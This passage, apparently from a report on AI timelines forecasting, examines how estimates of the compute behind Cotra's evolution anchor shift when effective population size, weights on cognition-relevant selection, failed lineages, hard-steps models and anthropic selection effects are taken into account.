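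Counting a shorter period also reduces the total less than one might expect. Ahuja and Schmidt report an argument by Ege Erdil that all the capabilities relevant to general intelligence developed within the last 10 million years, since roughly when the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split from those of gorillas. Counting the human line over only that period gives about 10^35 FLOP, a seventh of the full total, because nearly all hominin computation falls within it. This count leaves out any groundwork that earlier brains provided. It also includes all the computation in later brains, although much of the selection on them had nothing to do with intelligence.

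### Census and effective population size

The populations in the table are census populations, meaning the number of animals alive. Geneticists often use a different measure, effective population size. This is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation by chance at the same rate as the real one. In the idealised population, the size stays constant, mating is random and every member has the same chance of having offspring.

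Effective size is usually much smaller than the census size. In many species, a few individuals have most of the young. Populations also sometimes crash, and the genetic variation they lose doesn't return when numbers recover. When a population changes in size, its effective size is roughly the harmonic mean of its size in each generation, which gives small values much more influence than an ordinary average does.

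Suppose that a population has a million members for nine generations and a thousand for one. The ordinary average is about 900,000. The harmonic mean is:

10 / (9/1,000,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 9,900

One bad generation in ten lowers the effective size by a factor of about 90. Geneticists usually put the long-term effective size of the human population at about 10^4, although billions of people are alive now.

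The next table uses effective population sizes instead of census sizes. The hominin value of 10^4 is the usual estimate for humans, and the other values are assumed round numbers.

| Stage | Census population | Effective population | Total using effective population (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early worm-like animals | 10^15 | 10^6 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Early vertebrates | 10^9 | 10^6 | 9.5 × 10^31 |
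| Small mammals | 10^8 | 10^5 | 4.9 × 10^32 |
| Primates | 10^6 | 10^5 | 5.4 × 10^33 |
| Hominins | 10^6 | 10^4 | 1.1 × 10^33 |
| Total | 7.7 × 10^35 FLOP | | 7.1 × 10^33 |

The total falls by a factor of about 100, to seven orders of magnitude below 10^41. Primates now account for about three-quarters of the computation, because effective population size varies much less between worms and apes than census population size does.

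The census population is the right choice for the evolution anchor as Cotra defines it, because the anchor is an estimate of how much computation brains performed. An animal's brain performs as much computation whether or not its species has gone through a population crash. Using the effective population size would leave out most of the brains that existed.

Effective size is more relevant to how much of that computation the search needed. Let N be the census size, Ne the effective size and μ the rate at which a certain kind of helpful mutation appears in each copy of a gene. Each animal has two copies, so 2Nμ of these mutations appear per generation. If the mutation gives an advantage s, its chance of spreading to the whole population is about 2s × Ne/N. The number of helpful mutations that appear and go on to spread is then:

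2Nμ × 2s × Ne/N = 4 × Ne × μ × s

In this approximation the census size cancels out, so a real population of a million with an effective size of 10,000 accumulates helpful mutations no faster than an idealised population of 10,000. Someone rerunning the search on a computer could therefore simulate far fewer brains and get the same rate of progress.

This fits Cotra's suggestion that engineers could use smaller populations than nature did. She reasons that a natural population's size depends on how many animals its niche can support and isn't optimized to save computation, in a passage quoted in a comment on *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*.

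The lower figure may be too low. Geneticists estimate long-term effective size from the variation that survives today, so the estimate mainly reflects the worst population crashes. A helpful mutation that appears and spreads between crashes does so in a much larger population. The effective size that matters for adaptation could therefore be well above 10^4, which would put the computation needed between 7 × 10^33 and 8 × 10^35 FLOP on these inputs.

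### One species against all animals

Shulman and Bostrom count fewer than 10^18 neurons in all humans before agriculture and about 10^25 in all animals. These counts compare one species with the whole animal kingdom at a single moment, late in the human lineage, when its brains were largest.

The share was even smaller when human ancestors were small mammals. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so a species of 10^8 animals with that many neurons each would have fewer than 10^16 neurons in total, less than a billionth of 10^25.

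These gaps are wider than the five orders of magnitude between the lineage-only tally and Cotra's total. Measured in FLOP/s, humans before agriculture were only three orders of magnitude below Cotra's nematodes. The neuron counts differ by seven, for two reasons:

- Human neurons have many synapses, as Shulman and Bostrom point out. The human brain's 10^15 FLOP/s works out at 10^4 per neuron, ten times the 1,000 FLOP/s of a very simple neuron model. Allowing for this reduces the gap by one order of magnitude.
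- At 1,000 FLOP/s each, Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 animal neurons perform 10^28 FLOP/s, a thousand times as much as Cotra's nematodes. This accounts for the other three.

The size of the gap therefore depends on both the whole-biosphere total and the lineage-only total. Counting only ancestral populations lowers Cotra's 10^41 FLOP by five orders of magnitude. It lowers the estimate by more than eight if the whole-biosphere total is instead 3 × 10^44 FLOP, which the neurons Shulman and Bostrom count would perform over a billion years at 1,000 FLOP/s each.

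## The case for counting only the share of selection that favoured intelligence

An animal can have neurons, or even be a human ancestor, without contributing much to the search for intelligence. If a nematode survives because its tough skin keeps out a fungus, and an early mammal survives a cold winter because of its thick fur, selection has favoured the skin and the fur rather than the brains. The whole-biosphere tally still includes all the computation in both brains, and the lineage-only tally includes all of the mammal's if its species was ancestral to humans.

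The middle view weights each group's computation by how far selection rewarded better cognition, such as learning, memory and problem-solving, and then adds up the results. The other two positions are special cases that use only weights of 1 and 0. Counting the whole biosphere gives 10^41 FLOP, and counting only the human line gives about 8 × 10^35. Under the middle view, nematodes can have a weight above 0 and human ancestors a weight below 1.

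It helps to split the weight into two factors:

relevance weight = share of selection that acted on cognition × share of those improvements that general intelligence needs

Suppose that a tenth of the selection on a species of moth favours a better brain. Nearly all of that tenth improves the moth's ability to follow scents, and only a thousandth of it would help to build a general intelligence. The moth's weight in the estimate is then 0.1 × 0.001 = 10^-4. Both factors are probably much higher for human ancestors, but they could still be below 1.

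### Why most selection had other targets

Shulman and Bostrom think that only a small portion of the selection on Earth favoured intelligence. One reason is that a better brain can use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection may favour a simpler brain even where cleverer animals find more food.

Intelligence is also less useful to animals with short lives, because an animal that will probably be eaten within a month has little time to benefit from what it learns. Where selection for intelligence is weak, each helpful change spreads slowly, which delays later changes that build on it.

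A great deal of selection acts on contests between parasites and immune systems. Biologists call these Red Queen races, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place. The host evolves a defence, the parasite evolves a way around it, and after many rounds both have changed a lot but neither is better off.

Shulman and Bostrom also list faults in how evolution searches. It can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse although a much better design exists further away. An engineer could notice this and make the search explore more widely, or set intelligence tests that gradually become harder. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it doesn't exploit the fact that similar mutations often have similar effects.

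The relevance weight should reflect energy demands, slow maturation, short lives and parasites, because they reduce the share of selection that acted on cognition. Local optima and repeated lethal mutations don't belong in it, because they slow natural selection whatever it is selecting for. Correcting for them means assuming that engineers search better than nature does, whereas the evolution anchor assumes that the two are about equally efficient.

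Shulman and Bostrom combined all these inefficiencies and thought that avoiding them could plausibly save many orders of magnitude. They couldn't find a basis for even a rough estimate, and wrote that the savings could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Applied to Cotra's total, these three values give very different results:

| Saving (orders of magnitude) | What remains of 10^41 FLOP | Comparison |
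|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^36 | About the lineage-only tally |
| 10 | 10^31 | About the lowest of Cotra's anchors based on the brain's speed |
| 25 | 10^16 | Ten seconds of one human brain |

The last value is too low to be a realistic estimate of the compute the search needs, since a single human brain performs 10^24 FLOP while growing up. Shulman and Bostrom were subtracting from a range that reached 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Reducing the top of that range by 25 orders of magnitude leaves 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 300 times what one brain performs while growing up.

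### What genes show about the targets of selection

Parasites and cold winters affected human ancestors too, so the same reasoning should lower the weight given to those ancestors. Selection leaves traces in DNA that geneticists can use to see which genes it acted on.

The best-known numbers on viruses come from *Viruses are a dominant driver of protein adaptation in mammals* (Enard, Cai and colleagues, 2016). The team started with 9,861 proteins shared by all 24 mammals they compared, and used published laboratory work to identify 1,256 that physically interact with viruses. More than 80% of these have no known immune function. Many do basic work in the cell, and viruses use them.

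The estimate of how much of the proteins' evolution was adaptive comes from a version of the McDonald–Kreitman test. Some mutations change an amino acid, one of the building blocks of a protein, while others leave the protein the same. The test compares the ratio of the first kind to the second among the differences between humans and chimpanzees with the same ratio among the variants that differ from person to person. A helpful mutation spreads quickly through the population, so it adds to the differences between species but hardly at all to the variation within one. If the ratio is higher between the species than among people, some of the amino-acid changes between the species were probably adaptive.

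| Proteins | Amino-acid changes | Adaptive changes | Adaptive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to interact with viruses | 1,897 | 512 | 27% |
| All others | 14,370 | 1,293 | 9% |

The virus-interacting proteins accounted for about 12% of all the changes but 28% of the adaptive ones. From this, Enard and colleagues concluded that viruses drove close to 30% of the adaptive changes in the proteins they studied.

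That conclusion attributes every adaptive change in these proteins to viruses. If the proteins had adapted at the same 9% rate as the others, they would still have had about 170 adaptive changes. The excess is about 340, or 19% of all the adaptive changes. But Enard and colleagues consider their figure an underestimate, because biologists hadn't yet found all the proteins that viruses use and because hosts can also adapt in proteins that viruses don't interact with. The list of known virus-interacting proteins has since grown, and according to *Insights into longevity and virus-driven adaptation from Myotis bat genomes*, researchers have found extra adaptation across mammals in a set of 5,527 of them.

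The original study also found this pattern in other mammals. Across the 24 species, virus-interacting proteins had about twice as many adaptive changes as comparable proteins. The proteins that hepatitis C uses showed no excess of adaptive changes, as expected, because the virus has no known close relatives in most mammals and so shouldn't have affected their evolution much.

Several coronaviruses enter cells through aminopeptidase N, an enzyme on the cell surface, and some of them need the enzyme to have a sugar attached at a particular point. Different groups of mammals have lost that attachment point 11 separate times, probably under pressure from ancient coronaviruses. These changes had no obvious connection to intelligence.

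Immune genes are also frequent targets of positive selection in other animals. Nandakumar, Lundberg and colleagues (2025) note in *Positive Selection on Mammalian Immune Genes* that genome-wide studies of various groups have repeatedly found this, and they analysed more than 1,100 immune genes in rodents.

The closest living relatives of humans show a mixture of targets. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic landscapes of natural selection in great apes*, scanned the genomes of 134 wild-born chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans for recent positive selection, in which a helpful variant becomes more common. Only seven categories of genes stood out after they corrected for the number of tests:

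- hearing in bonobos;
- the control of certain immune cells in one chimpanzee subspecies;
- the response to a group of plant compounds in western gorillas;
- two overlapping categories related to keratin, a protein in hair, and one possibly related to energy use in mountain gorillas;
- the control of how cells take in material in Sumatran orangutans.

None of these categories covers learning or reasoning, though one for fearful behaviour in Bornean orangutans narrowly missed the cut-off. The evidence is thin, since four of the seven categories are based on only two genes each. Some individual genes with roles in the nervous system also showed signs of selection, including CNTNAP2 in bonobos, western gorillas and several chimpanzee subspecies.

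### Selection on people in the last 10,000 years

Ancient DNA shows how genetic variants became more or less common over time. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, along with 6,438 modern ones. The study looked for variants whose frequency kept moving in one direction by more than migration and chance could explain, and found 479 places in the genome with a more than 99% probability of selection.

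Variants that affect blood, immunity and inflammation were three to eight times as common among selected variants as among similar random ones. Variants linked to mental and psychiatric traits were no more common than expected. At first sight, this suggests that very little recent selection acted on the brain.

Another test in the same study points the other way. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants associated with a trait in people today. The average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years. The signals for this and two related traits (years of schooling and household income) disappeared only after Akbari and colleagues removed between 449 and 1,056 locations in the genome from the analysis. Selection on the brain can be spread across so many variants that hardly any of them stands out, whereas a few immune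 variants can change quickly enough to be detected individually.

*Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* reports a similar rise in a score for general cognition among 3,244 ancient West Eurasians from roughly the last 19,000 years. A score based on language-related variants in a set of fast-evolving DNA regions stayed flat. The people in both studies came from the same part of the world, and the samples may overlap, so this is only partly independent support.

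It is also unclear what selection was favouring. There are no intelligence test results from the Bronze Age, and the variants that raise scores today overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes. Selection could have acted on metabolism and changed the cognitive score as a side effect. Akbari and colleagues found no trend in the genetic score for brain volume.

The last 10,000 years may also be a poor guide to earlier periods. Farming, larger settlements and livestock probably exposed people to more disease, and Akbari and colleagues found that selection on immune traits intensified in the Bronze Age. Evidence from other regions is more limited. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) tested 7,244 people from five regions, including Africa and the Americas, and found 31 significant signals of selection.

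### How far this lowers the weight on human ancestors

The genetic evidence supports a weight below 1 for human ancestors, but the reduction is small on the scale of these estimates. If viruses account for 30% of adaptation and all the rest improved cognition, the first factor in the weight is 0.7. If only 1% of adaptation improved cognition, the factor is 0.01, a reduction of two orders of magnitude.

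A much lower share would be hard to justify for hominins. The table for Enard and colleagues' study contains 1,805 adaptive changes since the split from chimpanzees. Even if only one of them improved cognition, the share would be about 1 in 1,800, or just over three orders of magnitude below 1. More than one probably did, since human brains have roughly tripled in size since the early hominins. The study also covers only proteins, while much of the brain's evolution may have happened in the DNA that controls when and where genes are active.

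This argument is rough because it treats every adaptive change as an equal amount of selection. It also covers only about the last seven million years.

For older ancestors, the evidence is less direct. *Comparative genomics of human brain and immune gene preservation across species* reports that genes active in the human brain are more likely than those active in the immune system to also occur outside the primates, and that brain genes probably predate the primates. This counts against Ege Erdil's argument about the last 10 million years, which would in effect give early mammals a weight of 0. But the age of a gene doesn't show how much of the selection on early mammals favoured cognition.

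Selection on human ancestors, like selection on insects, had many targets besides intelligence, so the objection to counting insects applies in part to counting ancestors. But some of the selection on ancestors demonstrably led to a human brain, so their weight can't be close to 0 throughout.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only three groups. The first is small invertebrates, with Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP. The second is mammals outside the human line. If there were always about 10^11 wild mammals, as there are today, and each brain ran at a mouse's 10^12 FLOP/s, together they would perform 10^23 FLOP/s, or 7 × 10^38 FLOP over 220 million years. The third is the human line, with 8 × 10^35 FLOP. A full calculation would also need to include birds, fish and octopuses.

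The weights of 0.1 for the human line and 0.01 for other mammals are guesses for illustration. With these weights, the human line contributes 8 × 10^34 FLOP and other mammals contribute 7 × 10^36 FLOP. In the next table, only the weight on small invertebrates changes.

| Weight on small invertebrates | Their contribution (FLOP) | Total for all three groups (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^41 | 10^41 |
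| 10^-2 | 10^39 | 10^39 |
| 10^-4 | 10^37 | 1.7 × 10^37 |
| 10^-6 | 10^35 | 7.2 × 10^36 |
| 0 | 0 | 7.1 × 10^36 |

Lowering the weight by six orders of magnitude lowers the total by only about four. The total falls in proportion to the weight at first. Below a weight of about 10^-4, other mammals contribute most of the total, so giving a worm a weight of zero instead of a millionth changes the total little.

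The weight on the human line hardly affects the total in this example. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 would increase the lowest totals by about a tenth, whereas raising the weight on other mammals from 0.01 to 0.1 would increase them almost tenfold. Someone who accepts the middle position and dismisses worms must still decide how much mice and bats count. If mice and bats also get a weight of 10^-6, the total falls to about 2 × 10^35 FLOP, which is lower than even the lineage-only tally because human ancestors no longer count in full.

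The result also depends on the original estimate for small animals. At 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, the 10^24 insect neurons in Shulman and Bostrom's count come to 3 × 10^43 FLOP over a billion years. A weight of 10^-6 reduces this to 3 × 10^37, which is still about four times the contribution of the other two groups.

### The problem of setting the weights

The main objection to this method is that nobody has a principled way to choose the weights. Someone who can give each group any weight between 0 and 1 could get almost any total up to the whole-biosphere tally, and might choose weights that support a conclusion they already hold.

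The literature so far supports this. Ahuja and Schmidt list the effect of several criticisms on the anchor in FLOP, but they mark the inefficiency of evolution as "not quantified". Marius Hobbhahn, whose criticism they cite for this point, responded by cutting the anchor's weight in the forecast from Cotra's 10% to 3%. The lower weight reflects doubt about the whole hypothesis and doesn't identify which animals' computation was irrelevant. Yampolskiy repeats Shulman and Bostrom's remark that engineers might need clever search to reduce the computation by as many as thirty orders of magnitude to make the approach practical, but that figure doesn't measure how much of nature's computation was relevant.

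A defender can reply that the other two methods also choose weights. Giving a nematode a weight of exactly 1 or exactly 0 needs as much justification as giving it 10^-4, and 1 and 0 are probably both wrong. Writing the weights down at least shows where two people disagree and whether the disagreement matters. In the worked example, it doesn't matter whether worms get 10^-6 or 0.

The first factor in the weight, the share of selection that acts on cognition, can also be defined without guesswork. Members of a species differ in how many young they leave, and some of that variation is heritable. The first factor is the fraction of this heritable variation that comes from differences in cognition. Biologists could try to measure it in a living species, but not in a mammal that lived 100 million years ago. The second factor is harder, because nobody knows which improvements general intelligence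 needs.

This uncertainty affects a best guess and an upper limit differently. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a weight of 1 for small invertebrates and a 90% chance to 10^-6, with the other weights as in the example. The most likely total is 7 × 10^36 FLOP, but the probability-weighted average is about 10^40, and a safe upper limit has to stay at 10^41.

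## Whether failed searches count toward the cost of a success

Suppose a thousand people each spend a million dollars drilling for oil, and one of them finds it. That person spent only a million dollars. But someone who wants to find oil in similar terrain, and doesn't know where it is, should budget about a billion, because it takes a thousand wells on average to find oil once.

The lineage-only tally of about 8 × 10^35 FLOP counts only the lineage that led to humans, while the whole-biosphere tally also counts the lineages that didn't. A developer rerunning evolution wouldn't know in advance which simulated lineage would succeed, so the failures seem to belong in the estimate. How much they add depends on how many lucky events a success needs.

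### One piece of luck

Suppose that M lineages search independently. Each performs c FLOP per year and has a small, constant chance r per year of reaching human-level intelligence. Together they succeed at a rate of M × r, so the expected wait for the first success is 1/(Mr) years. By then, the expected amounts of computation are:

winner's work = c × 1/(Mr) = c/(Mr)

everyone's work = M × c/(Mr) = c/r

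The expected total computation doesn't depend on the number of lineages. If each lineage performs c FLOP per year and succeeds at a rate of r per year, one lineage searching alone would take 1/r years on average and perform c/r FLOP. M lineages would succeed M times sooner on average, but together they would still perform c/r FLOP. Someone who reruns the search without hindsight should therefore expect to need c/r FLOP, and counting only the successful lineage understates this by a factor of M.

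If M is a million, roughly the number of nematode species, the lineage-only total rises to 8 × 10^41 FLOP, eight times Cotra's figure. It is higher because the human line performed about four times as much computation per second as an average nematode species, and because Cotra rounded the length of time down by about half.

### Several pieces of luck in a row

Human intelligence may have needed several lucky changes, one after another. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed a model of evolution with such changes, which he later called hard steps. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, defines a hard step as one that would eventually happen given unlimited time but is improbable in the time available. His example is throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy in hundreds of throws but hard in a dozen. The average wait is 42 throws, and the chance of success within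 a dozen is about 24%, which is much higher than the chance of a hard step in evolution happening in the time available.

If a step takes a years on average, the chance that it happens within T years is 1 − e^(−T/a). As *Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* notes in its review of Carter's formula, this is close to T/a when a is much longer than the time available. If n such steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all is about:

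T^n / (n! × a1 × a2 × … × an)

Time appears here to the power n. With six hard steps, a lineage that runs for twice as long has 2^6 = 64 times the chance of success. Doubling the number of lineages only doubles the chance. M lineages running for a time T therefore have the same chance as one lineage running for a longer time S when:

S^n = M × T^n, so S = M^(1/n) × T

Long runs do better because a lineage keeps the steps it has already taken. In a thousand short runs, many lineages may take the first step, but nearly all run out of time before taking the next.

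This argument comes from a discussion about planets on the forum LessWrong, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. The AI researcher John Schulman (not the Carl Shulman who wrote with Bostrom) wrote there that running N independent computations and selecting one is "way less useful than doing an N times longer serial computation". Ege Erdil, who started the discussion, used Carter's power law to estimate how much less useful. This report extends the argument to lineages on one planet.

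The model does allow that step. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) points out that the T^n rule still holds when adding up different planets, or parts of planets, with different amounts of life. The paper also notes that researchers have used the same mathematics for cancer since 1953. A cell usually needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous, and each would take far longer than a human lifetime to appear in any particular cell. About 40% of people develop cancer anyway, because a body has about 3 × 10^13 cells. With six mutations, the M^(1/n) rule gives the whole body the same risk as a single cell that lived about 180 times as long.

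The next table applies the rule to a million lineages.

| Hard steps (n) | How many times longer one lineage must run | Lineage-only total × that factor (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 8 × 10^41 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 8 × 10^38 |
| 3 | 100 | 8 × 10^37 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 × 10^36 |

The last column gives the compute a developer would need to match the chance of all million lineages by running one lineage for longer. On Earth, a run ten times as long would have taken 6 billion years from the first neurons. The planet will become too hot for animals well before then, but a simulation has no such deadline. With six hard steps, failed lineages still raise the compute needed for a success, but a million of them raise it only tenfold.

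### How many steps came after the first neurons?

The timing of events in Earth's history gives a rough value for n. Shulman and Bostrom explain why with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. People have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. We hear only from those who finish in time. For them, the two easiest locks take roughly as long as expected, but each of the other three takes about 0.2 to 0.3 hours. Even a lock with an average time of a million years would look the same, because anyone it delayed for longer didn't finish. The time left at the end of the hour is also about as long as each hard lock took.

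The time that Earth has left should be similar to the average gap between hard steps. Carter estimated that about 1 billion of some 6 billion habitable years remain, which suggests four to eight hard steps, with six fitting best. Using a window of 5.4 billion years, Hanson and colleagues estimated 3.9 steps from the 1.1 billion years that remain and 12.5 from the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear. They used six as a middle value and 3 to 12 as a plausible range.

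Most of these steps came before there were any neurons. Carter's candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large multicellular animals, and humans, and only humans appeared after the first animals. The model gives a similar result. If the appearance of humans was the last of six hard steps, the other five should fall at random over the 4.3 billion years before it. The chance that none of them fell within the last 600 million years is about 47%, and the chance that exactly one did is 38%. Counting humans, the period covered by the evolution anchor therefore probably contains one or two steps that were hard for the planet, for which the table gives a factor of a million or a thousand.

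A step can also be hard for a single species but not for a planet with many species. Suppose a change would take a trillion years on average in one species. Among a million species, it would happen somewhere after about a million years, too soon to leave one of the long gaps that Carter's method relies on. So there could have been well over two steps that were hard for a single lineage, and we can't tell how many from the timing of events in Earth's history.

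### Branches of one tree

The M^(1/n) rule treats lineages as separate runs from the same starting point, but lineages are branches of a tree. When a species makes an important step, its descendants can split into many species, each of which inherits that step and can make the next one.

The formula can allow for this. Let M1 be the number of lineages in a position to take step 1, M2 the number in a position to take step 2, and so on. One lineage would have to run longer by a factor of:

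(M1 × M2 × … × Mn)^(1/n)

This factor is the geometric mean of the numbers of lineages that can try for each step. If a million lineages can try for step 1 but only one can try for each later step, the factor is M^(1/n), as before. If each successful species quickly gives rise to a million new ones, the factor is a million, however many steps there are.

The human line is probably somewhere in between. Suppose, for illustration, that there were three hard steps, and that the lineages able to attempt them numbered a million animal species for the first, 6,000 mammals for the second and 500 primates for the third, roughly today's species counts. The cube root of their product, 3 × 10^12, is about 14,000, so the total comes to about 10^40 FLOP, compared with 8 × 10^37 for three steps under the simple rule. Inheritance makes parallel search much more effective and moves the answer back towards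 the whole-biosphere tally.

### When failures add little

The power law holds only when success is improbable. If one lineage had an even chance of success, a million lineages couldn't have 500,000 times that chance. A developer running one lineage at a time would need two attempts on average, regardless of how many species Earth has had. If a full-length run of one lineage succeeds with probability p, failures multiply the expected computation by at most 1/p. They could raise the lineage-only total a millionfold only if p were about one in a million or lower.

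It is hard to tell whether p is that low. Only one living species has built a technological civilisation, but the first to do so may have prevented others. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans have driven many species extinct, including all other hominins, and have taken over the niche of dominant tool-user. If the first intelligent species usually does this, a planet will have only one even when many of its lineages could have evolved intelligence.

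Only lineages with some chance of success count as trials. If a developer can tell in advance that some kinds of nervous system have no chance, they have no reason to simulate them, just as a geologist can rule out a slab of granite without drilling it. If only a thousand of the million lineages had any chance, M is a thousand, and the lineage-only total rises to 8 × 10^38 FLOP with one hard step and 8 × 10^36 with three. Intelligent animals outside the human line give some evidence about which lineages had a chance.

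Some evolutionary steps give a lineage only one attempt, so running evolution for longer doesn't help. Hanson and colleagues call these "try-once" steps. Shulman and Bostrom describe a possible case in which the first kind of nervous system to appear fills the available niches and keeps out better designs. If only one kind in a thousand can develop into human-level intelligence, a developer needs about a thousand fresh starts. These might take fairly little compute. The worm-like stage of the human line took about 2.5 × 10^34 FLOP, so a thousand reruns would take 2.5 × 10^37, about 30 times the whole lineage-only tally. But this assumes that the developer can recognise a dead end at the worm stage. If it shows only much later, each failed attempt takes far more compute.

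### If failed lineages count, why not failed planets?

If nematodes count because nobody could have known which lineage would succeed, then other planets where animals evolved brains but never reached human-level intelligence should count for the same reason. There may be many such planets. If so, Earth was lucky, and a rerun of evolution with 10^41 FLOP would probably fail.

We can't rule this out by pointing to our own existence, because of an observation selection effect. Only planets where intelligence evolved contain anyone to ask how likely it was. Similarly, if only people who struck oil wrote memoirs, every memoir would describe a success, whether one well in ten found oil or one in ten million.

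Shulman and Bostrom describe two extreme possibilities. In one, which they call Non-hard Intelligence, brains can improve smoothly from the simplest nervous systems, and human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. In the other, Hard Intelligence, it develops on only one such planet in 10^1000. In both cases, every civilisation finds that evolution produced its own ancestors.

Mark Xu applied the point to Cotra's anchor and noted that such estimates had mostly ignored the effect. He considered an easy case, in which intelligence evolves on one planet in ten, and a hard case, in which it evolves on one in 10^1000. If a developer had to rerun all of Earth's evolution until intelligence appeared, the compute needed would rise from 10^41 FLOP to 10^42 in the easy case, and no computer could manage it in the hard case.

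Philosophers disagree about how much people can learn from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom use a thought experiment to compare two answers. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how the coin landed.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of all observers. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% of people would be after tails, so finding yourself in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. If you also accept the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is itself evidence for possibilities with more observers. This favours tails by a factor of 100, which cancels the first effect and makes the odds even.

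Under SSA, our existence is no evidence for either Hard or Non-hard Intelligence over the other, because all civilisations in both cases make the same basic observation. Under SIA, Non-hard Intelligence becomes 10^1000 times as likely, because it produces 10^1000 times as many observers. Shulman and Bostrom qualify this because our civilisation appeared late in Earth's history and sees no others, which fits moderate difficulty better than very low difficulty. They also note that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. SIA even implies that anyone who thinks there is the slightest chance of infinitely many observers like us must become certain that they exist.

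Under SSA, we can still learn something from Earth's history, because the selection effect covers only what observers need in order to exist. Echolocation, for example, isn't necessary for human intelligence. If we started out thinking it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets like ours, finding it on Earth would make the 100% figure 100 times as likely as the 1% figure. The same reasoning applies to intelligence in animals that aren't human ancestors.

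### How large the correction for planets might be

Planets where nervous systems never appeared don't add to the estimated computation, because no neural computation happens there and developers don't have to repeat the origin of life. Erdil therefore suggested that it matters most whether the unlikely steps came early or late. Luck in the origin of life wouldn't matter, but if the change from apes to humans was extremely lucky, evolution can't provide a good upper limit on the computation needed to develop AI.

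He started by multiplying the compute estimate by 1/p, where p is the chance that this amount of computation is enough. Schulman's remark suggested a smaller correction, but Erdil replied that it didn't solve the whole problem. In an infinite universe, the number of failed planets has no limit, so neither does any correction that keeps growing with it.

To limit the number, Erdil turned to Hanson and colleagues' model of "grabby" civilisations, which expand quickly and visibly change the space they occupy. Ahuja and Schmidt report that in the model's median scenario, one such civilisation appears for every 10^20 planets. The M^(1/n) rule then gives these factors:

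| Hard steps (n) | Factor for 10^20 planets | 10^41 FLOP × that factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10^10 | 10^51 |
| 3 | 5 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 12 | 50 | 5 × 10^42 |

Erdil used about ten steps, which gives a factor of 100. Ahuja and Schmidt conclude that the correction is anywhere from nothing to six orders of magnitude, which puts the anchor between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP. The top of their range is close to the result for three hard steps, the fewest that Hanson and colleagues consider plausible.

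They warn that these numbers depend heavily on Hanson's model. Civilisations that never expand could be much more common than grabby ones, in which case fewer planets have failed and the correction is smaller. The calculation also includes planets that failed before they had any neurons. But a try-once step after the first neurons would make the correction larger, because a longer run can't make up for failing it.

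A commenter in the LessWrong discussion wondered whether evolution on Earth might just as well have been unlucky, in which case the correction should widen the range in both directions without moving its centre. Erdil answered that we see no other civilisations, which suggests that at least one step on the way to ours was very lucky.

### Was the last step to humans a hard one?

The argument for making no correction is based on timing. Erdil places the rise of general intelligence within a period of 10 million years, but hard steps should usually be hundreds of millions of years apart. He reasoned that for the change from apes to humans to be a hard step, Earth's history would have to include around a hundred hard steps, far more than the evidence allows. He said he remained unsure about the argument.

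Whether the timing of the last step fits a hard-step model depends on when the wait for it began. In such a model, the change itself can be quick, but the time during which it could have happened and didn't should be long. With six hard steps in 5.4 billion years, a given gap has about a 50% chance of being 600 million years or shorter. So if any animal lineage could have made the breakthrough, its timing is ordinary for a hard step. If only apes could have made it, the wait began about 25 million years ago, and the chance of such a short gap is about 3%.

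Shulman and Bostrom draw a weaker conclusion than Erdil. They infer from the timing evidence that human ancestors took no more than one hard step after separating from the chimpanzee line some 6 million years ago. This counts against a long series of lucky changes in recent human evolution, but it doesn't rule out a single very lucky one. Carter names the development of the large human brain as the last hard step.

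### Were there any hard steps?

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) questions whether evolution had any hard steps. It examines the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. People consider these steps improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations for why each step seems to have happened only once.

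An event may look unique because the evidence of other attempts has disappeared. More than a billion years ago, the ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic structures by taking in bacteria, and biologists long considered this unique. But a group of amoebas did something similar only 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists know of three such species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If the amoebas had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today would know that it had happened twice.

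The other explanation is that the first lineage to make a change prevents others from repeating it by filling the niche or altering the environment. For example, oxygen released by photosynthesis destroyed the conditions in which life first appeared.

Mills and colleagues also explain the late arrival of humans without hard steps. People can live permanently only where there is at least 53% to 59% as much oxygen as in today's atmosphere, and the air reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago. On this account, intelligence came late because Earth has been suitable for humans for only the last 9% of its history. They don't claim to have disproved the hard-step model. They propose testing their own explanation, which predicts that signs of oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

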